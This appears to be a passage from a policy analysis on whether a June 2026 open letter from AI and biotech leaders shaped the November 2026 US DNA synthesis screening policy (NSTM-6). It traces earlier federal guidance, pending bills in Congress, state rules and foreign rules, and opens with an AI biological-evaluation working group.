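In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety in China, launched a working group that aims to produce better evidence. Its participants evaluate the biological abilities of AI systems in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) points out that two evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they used different settings, and that published reports don't always list those settings. The group plans a standard template for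 reporting results and a list of research priorities.

This group has the clearest connection to the July 2025 statement of any follow-up, because the same forum convened both. Brian Tse of Concordia AI also signed the statement. But the forum planned from the start to work on evaluations, so the group might well exist without the statement. The group will not certify models or decide whether companies may release them, and its guidance will be voluntary. NTI doesn't publish the list of members, so outsiders can't easily check whether they follow their own advice.

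One of the group's first exercises could help explain why experts draw different conclusions from studies such as the laboratory trial. Participants will each say what they would do about a model's safeguards and release, given the same finding. If they disagree, they will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or tolerate different amounts of risk. More laboratory trials could settle disagreements about the evidence, but not about how much risk to tolerate.

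## Did the letter on DNA synthesis screening change United States rules?

The open letter probably had little influence on the White House's decision to tighten its policy on synthesis screening in November 2026, five months after the letter came out. President Trump had ordered a new policy 13 months before the letter, and most of the main provisions have older sources. The signatories had instead asked for a law covering every supplier of synthetic DNA, and Congress has not passed one.

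### One request from people who often disagree

The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation organised the letter around a single request, a law requiring screening and recordkeeping. The law would apply to sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA and to manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. In the text the Foundation for American Innovation published, the signatories argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know somebody can trace the order.

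GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a notice in a biotechnology magazine, says screening is widely seen as "both pro-AI and pro-safety", which helps to explain the range of signatories. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed alongside the heads of rival AI companies. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the board of the DNA manufacturers' consortium, represented the suppliers. The scientists included David Baker, a Nobel laureate who designs proteins, and Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of gain-of-function research. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity in Trump's White House, also signed, as did Elizabeth Cameron, who did a similar job under Democratic presidents.

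Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary who now heads NTI, wrote that she signed the letter because ordering DNA is the point where a digital design becomes physical. She considered screening one of several safeguards the country needs, along with controls on access to biological AI tools.

Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies and signed the letter, explains in The Scientist why his industry is asking for regulation. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that screens may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't.

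This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't mean that the suppliers should decide what it requires. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy analysis from Johns Hopkins University, lists regulatory capture among the challenges, meaning that companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, a large supplier can spread the cost of an approved screening system over far more orders than a start-up can, so it might not mind an expensive standard.

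The letter doesn't specify a bill, agency, penalty or minimum length of DNA, so it has few distinctive details to look for in later policies.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Screening policy long predates the current worry about AI. In 2002, scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by the government and private bodies. According to JCVI, a genomics institute, the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, had recommended screening guidelines by 2006.

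The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009, the year the manufacturers founded their consortium. HHS received 22 responses in 60 days, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a meeting to collect more opinions. HHS released the final version in October 2010. Its news release, *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010), presented the guidance as a balance between the promise of synthetic DNA and its risks. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which HHS published in the Federal Register, extended the guidance to customers as well as suppliers. It also recommended that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, instead of only those from regulated organisms and toxins.

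Suppliers could ignore all of this guidance, but President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave them a financial reason to follow it. Agencies would make screening standards "a condition of federal funding" for life-science projects, according to an official explanation quoted in Science Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was responsible for writing the standards, published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024.

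ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. The companies had to declare that they screened orders and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records, according to a forum post from the time, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The letter's two main requests were already federal policy for publicly funded research two years before the letter was signed.

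The suppliers' duties under the framework began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Only nine days later, Trump signed executive order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and also suspended funding for some pathogen research.

| Date | Step | Whom it covered |
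|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Manufacturers found their screening consortium | Members |
| October 2010 | First HHS guidance | Suppliers, voluntarily |
| October 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Suppliers and customers, voluntarily |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Agencies that fund life science |
| April 2024 | OSTP framework | Recipients of federal funds, a year later |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | OSTP, which had to replace the framework |
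| Early 2026 | Senate bill, S. 3741 | Every supplier with American customers, if passed |
| 4 June 2026 | Open letter | Addressed to Congress |
| 5 November 2026 | NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal funds, fully from October 2027 |

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The replacement is called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. OSTP's deadline had been early August 2025, so it came out 15 months late. The policy still works through research funding, but it is much stricter than the 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

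- Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual letters of a DNA or RNA sequence) to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Check who the customer is, and report flagged orders to the authorities.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with a limited exception for offline use. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but this rule also covers what happens after the sale.

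The most important change may be who checks the suppliers. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will now set standards and verify the screening services, while HHS will maintain a public list of suppliers that qualify. NIST will also test screening services and suppliers by simulating attempts at misuse. Gammack had complained that screening was largely an honour system, which should no longer be true for orders paid for with federal grants.

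If a researcher breaks the rules, her whole institution can lose its funding immediately and for up to five years. Compliance will also count in federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Private citizens can sue under this law and keep part of the money recovered, so enforcement won't depend entirely on an agency noticing the violation.

The policy leaves out companies, laboratories and individuals that don't take federal research money. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI quotes a passage saying agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but nothing in the policy enforces this.

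The policy may also not last. NIST will do its part only if it has the money, and a future president can revise or withdraw the policy. In July 2025, the advocacy group ARI had warned OSTP of "policy whiplash" between administrations unless Congress put screening into law (*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, 2025). ARI had good grounds for the warning, since Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months and suppliers who had prepared for the 2024 framework learned within days that the government would replace it.

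It is too early to look for changes in practice. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, call the policy "a big step" in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). By 2030, they aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also say that advances in biology and AI already require better screening methods, and that they would give screening less priority if it became much less reliable. A supplier could therefore comply fully with NSTM-6 and still fail to stop a threat that the policy's drafters had not foreseen.

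### Looking for the letter in the policy

The letter could have changed NSTM-6 only if somebody involved in writing the policy knew of it, which is easy to believe. OSTP's staff were still working on the overdue policy when Senator Ossoff wrote to them, quoting the letter. He asked whether OSTP was considering stricter rules on DNA synthesis and what further authority it needed from Congress. Even if he had not written, an office responsible for screening would have been unlikely to miss a letter on the subject from the heads of the main AI companies.

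There is much less evidence that the letter changed what officials wanted. By June 2026, OSTP had already been under orders to produce a new policy for over a year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for screening by institutions that receive federal research funding, and for enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, a conservative think tank, cites the plan as evidence of the administration's support.

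The next step is to compare the texts. Most of the provisions in the policy were either missing from the letter or already present in an earlier federal document:

| Provision in NSTM-6 | In the letter? | Earlier federal source |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients buy only from suppliers that screen | No; the letter asks for a law covering all suppliers | 2023 executive order and 2024 framework |
| Screening from 50 nucleotides | No length given | 2024 framework, to take effect in October 2026 |
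| Records for eight years | Records, but no period | HHS guidance of 2010 |
| Verification instead of suppliers' own declarations | No | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Loss of funding for up to five years | No penalty given | Executive order 14292, May 2025 |
| Controls on benchtop synthesizers | Yes | 2024 framework, in a weaker form |

The numbers are especially informative because officials had many to choose from. In its guide to the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes screening in stretches of 200 nucleotides, with changes due on 13 October 2026 that included the lower threshold of 50. The funding penalties come almost directly from the May 2025 order, which told OSTP to include them. If officials borrowed any ideas in 2026, the Senate bill is a likelier source than the letter, because the bill contains detailed provisions for audits and tests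 that simulate an attack.

The policy's preamble contains Gammack's argument that responsible companies have had to compete against those that skip safeguards. The signatories didn't use this argument in the letter, so officials probably got it from the industry in some other way. The passage encouraging screening of all orders is closer to what the signatories wanted. It could be a concession to them, although ARI had urged OSTP a year earlier to cover whole institutions, not just their federally funded projects.

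The gap between what the signatories requested and what OSTP produced is weaker evidence that the letter had no influence than it may seem, because a president can attach conditions to research grants but generally needs Congress to regulate private sales between companies. An official fully persuaded by the letter might therefore have written much the same policy, though we would expect her to mention the need for a law or to include something that earlier documents did not contain.

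The letter could also have made OSTP publish sooner, which would be a real achievement, but the dates give little support for this. The policy on dangerous pathogen research, which Trump had requested in the same order, was also very late and appeared after the letter, on 20 July. The letter did not mention that research, so a simpler explanation for both dates is that OSTP was working through a backlog.

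OSTP had another reason to hurry in the autumn. Ram (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 on 2 October that a stricter screening standard was due to begin on 13 October and that the promised guidance had not appeared. The standard would require companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. NSTM-6 came out about three weeks after the 13 October date, which the government had set years before the letter.

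The letter's supporters don't seem to claim that it changed the rules either. Monrad and another co-founder of Sentinel Bio signed it. In their article on NSTM-6, Monrad and his colleagues thank "champions inside and outside of government" but never mention the letter. They have an obvious motive to tell funders that their public campaign worked, so the omission is slight evidence against the letter's influence.

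Some signatories may have influenced the policy before they signed the letter. Parker was running the White House biosecurity office when Trump signed the May 2025 order. Dean Ball, a fellow at one of the organisations behind the letter, had worked at OSTP and helped write the AI Action Plan. Becky Mackelprang directs security programmes at EBRC, the consortium of engineering biologists, which sent OSTP its own advice in June 2025. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) recommends reasonable ways of assessing screening and regular updates to the standards. As with Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, the same experts worked on both the statement and the policy, so they could account for much of what the two texts have in common even if the statement had no effect.

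Drafts of NSTM-6 from the spring of 2026 would settle most of the question of whether the letter changed the rules. If they contain the main provisions, the letter could have affected at most the final wording or the date. If a May draft lacks the passage on covering all orders and a July draft has it, the case that the letter had some influence would be much stronger. OSTP's reply to Ossoff, if it sent one, might also help.

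### Security politics, industry support and incidents

Hopkins attributes the political momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for putting screening into law, and biosecurity incidents. All three could have produced NSTM-6 without the letter, though some explain it better than others.

Security politics best explains the United States screening rules. Biden and Trump disagreed about nearly everything in AI policy, yet both made screening a condition of research funding, and Trump's version is stricter. A concern shared by both parties would explain this continuity. The letter dates from June 2026, so it cannot explain what happened in 2023 or 2025. Republicans who distrust the AI companies can also support screening as a defence against terrorists or foreign enemies without accepting those companies' claims about their products.

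Industry support is harder to separate from the letter because suppliers were among the signatories. It probably matters most because companies usually fight costly new rules, and a well-organised campaign by DNA manufacturers might have weakened NIST's role or delayed the policy further. Their support had been building for years through the consortium, so officials didn't need the letter to learn of it, though legislators who hadn't followed the subject might have.

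Incidents explain the early history better than the latest policy. The synthesis of poliovirus started the discussion, and Epstein and colleagues' account of reactive steps fits much of what came later. But an incident could explain why OSTP finished in November 2026 only if it happened at the right time. The AI hacking incidents that summer alarmed officials about AI in general, but they involved computer systems, not DNA, and the order to write the policy had come more than a year earlier.

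### Has Congress moved since June?

The signatories asked Congress to act "this session", which has only a few weeks left. Both chambers have bills on the subject. The Senate's S. 3741, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, set up audits, and order a review of the government's powers over biosecurity. AEI mentions another bipartisan proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would have NIST develop technical standards. It is less ambitious because nobody would have to use the standards.

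The House bill, H.R. 10197, was probably introduced after June, and so after the letter, unlike the Senate bill. The House numbers its bills in the order that members introduce them, and the previous House didn't reach 10,000 until the autumn of its second year. The letter may have encouraged a member to introduce the bill or persuaded colleagues to support it. But supporters of a Senate bill normally look for somebody to introduce one in the House too, so this could easily have happened without the letter.

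NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills, and its proposals cover much that the letter left undecided. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules for all suppliers and would review them every two years, while NIST would test screening services, including with AI-designed sequences. NTI wants the combined bill passed early in the next Congress, which starts in January. Its president had signed the request for action this session, so NTI seems to have accepted that this Congress won't pass the law. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

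This is a poor result for the letter, but seven months in an election year was not much time. Hopkins lists gridlock in Congress and limits on federal jurisdiction among the obstacles to a screening law, and neither has much to do with the quality of the experts' argument.

NSTM-6 could make a law either harder or easier to pass. Opponents of the recombinant DNA bills in the 1970s could point out that the NIH guidelines already worked, and opponents of a screening law could now make the same argument. But NIST will have had to write standards and verify screening services for the federal programme, and extending that system to private orders would be easier for Congress than designing a new one. Suppliers that have paid to qualify will also have more reason to want their competitors to do the same.

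### California and other countries

The signatories also asked states to consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California's Assembly Bill 1864, which would require screening within the state, must predate the letter, because the legislature normally stops accepting new bills in February. The bill had not yet passed when Gammack praised California for acting, though he worried that different rules in each state would be hard to administer. NTI said in November that nothing required suppliers to screen private orders, which suggests that no such rule was in force in California by then.

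Other governments had taken up screening before June 2026. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins describes New Zealand's work on screening as another parallel effort.

These cases are further evidence that a government doesn't need an open letter to become interested in screening. But they aren't independent of the American case, because DNA suppliers sell across borders and biosecurity specialists advise several governments. They also provide little evidence about what persuades a legislature to pass a law, which the signatories wanted.

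American policy may affect practice abroad more quickly than foreign laws do. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers will adopt American screening standards to keep their American customers, so no treaty would be needed. A German company that wants to sell DNA to a university laboratory with an NIH grant will have to qualify under NSTM-6. It might screen all its orders for convenience, but the American policy won't require it to screen orders from private companies, whether they are in Munich or Boston.
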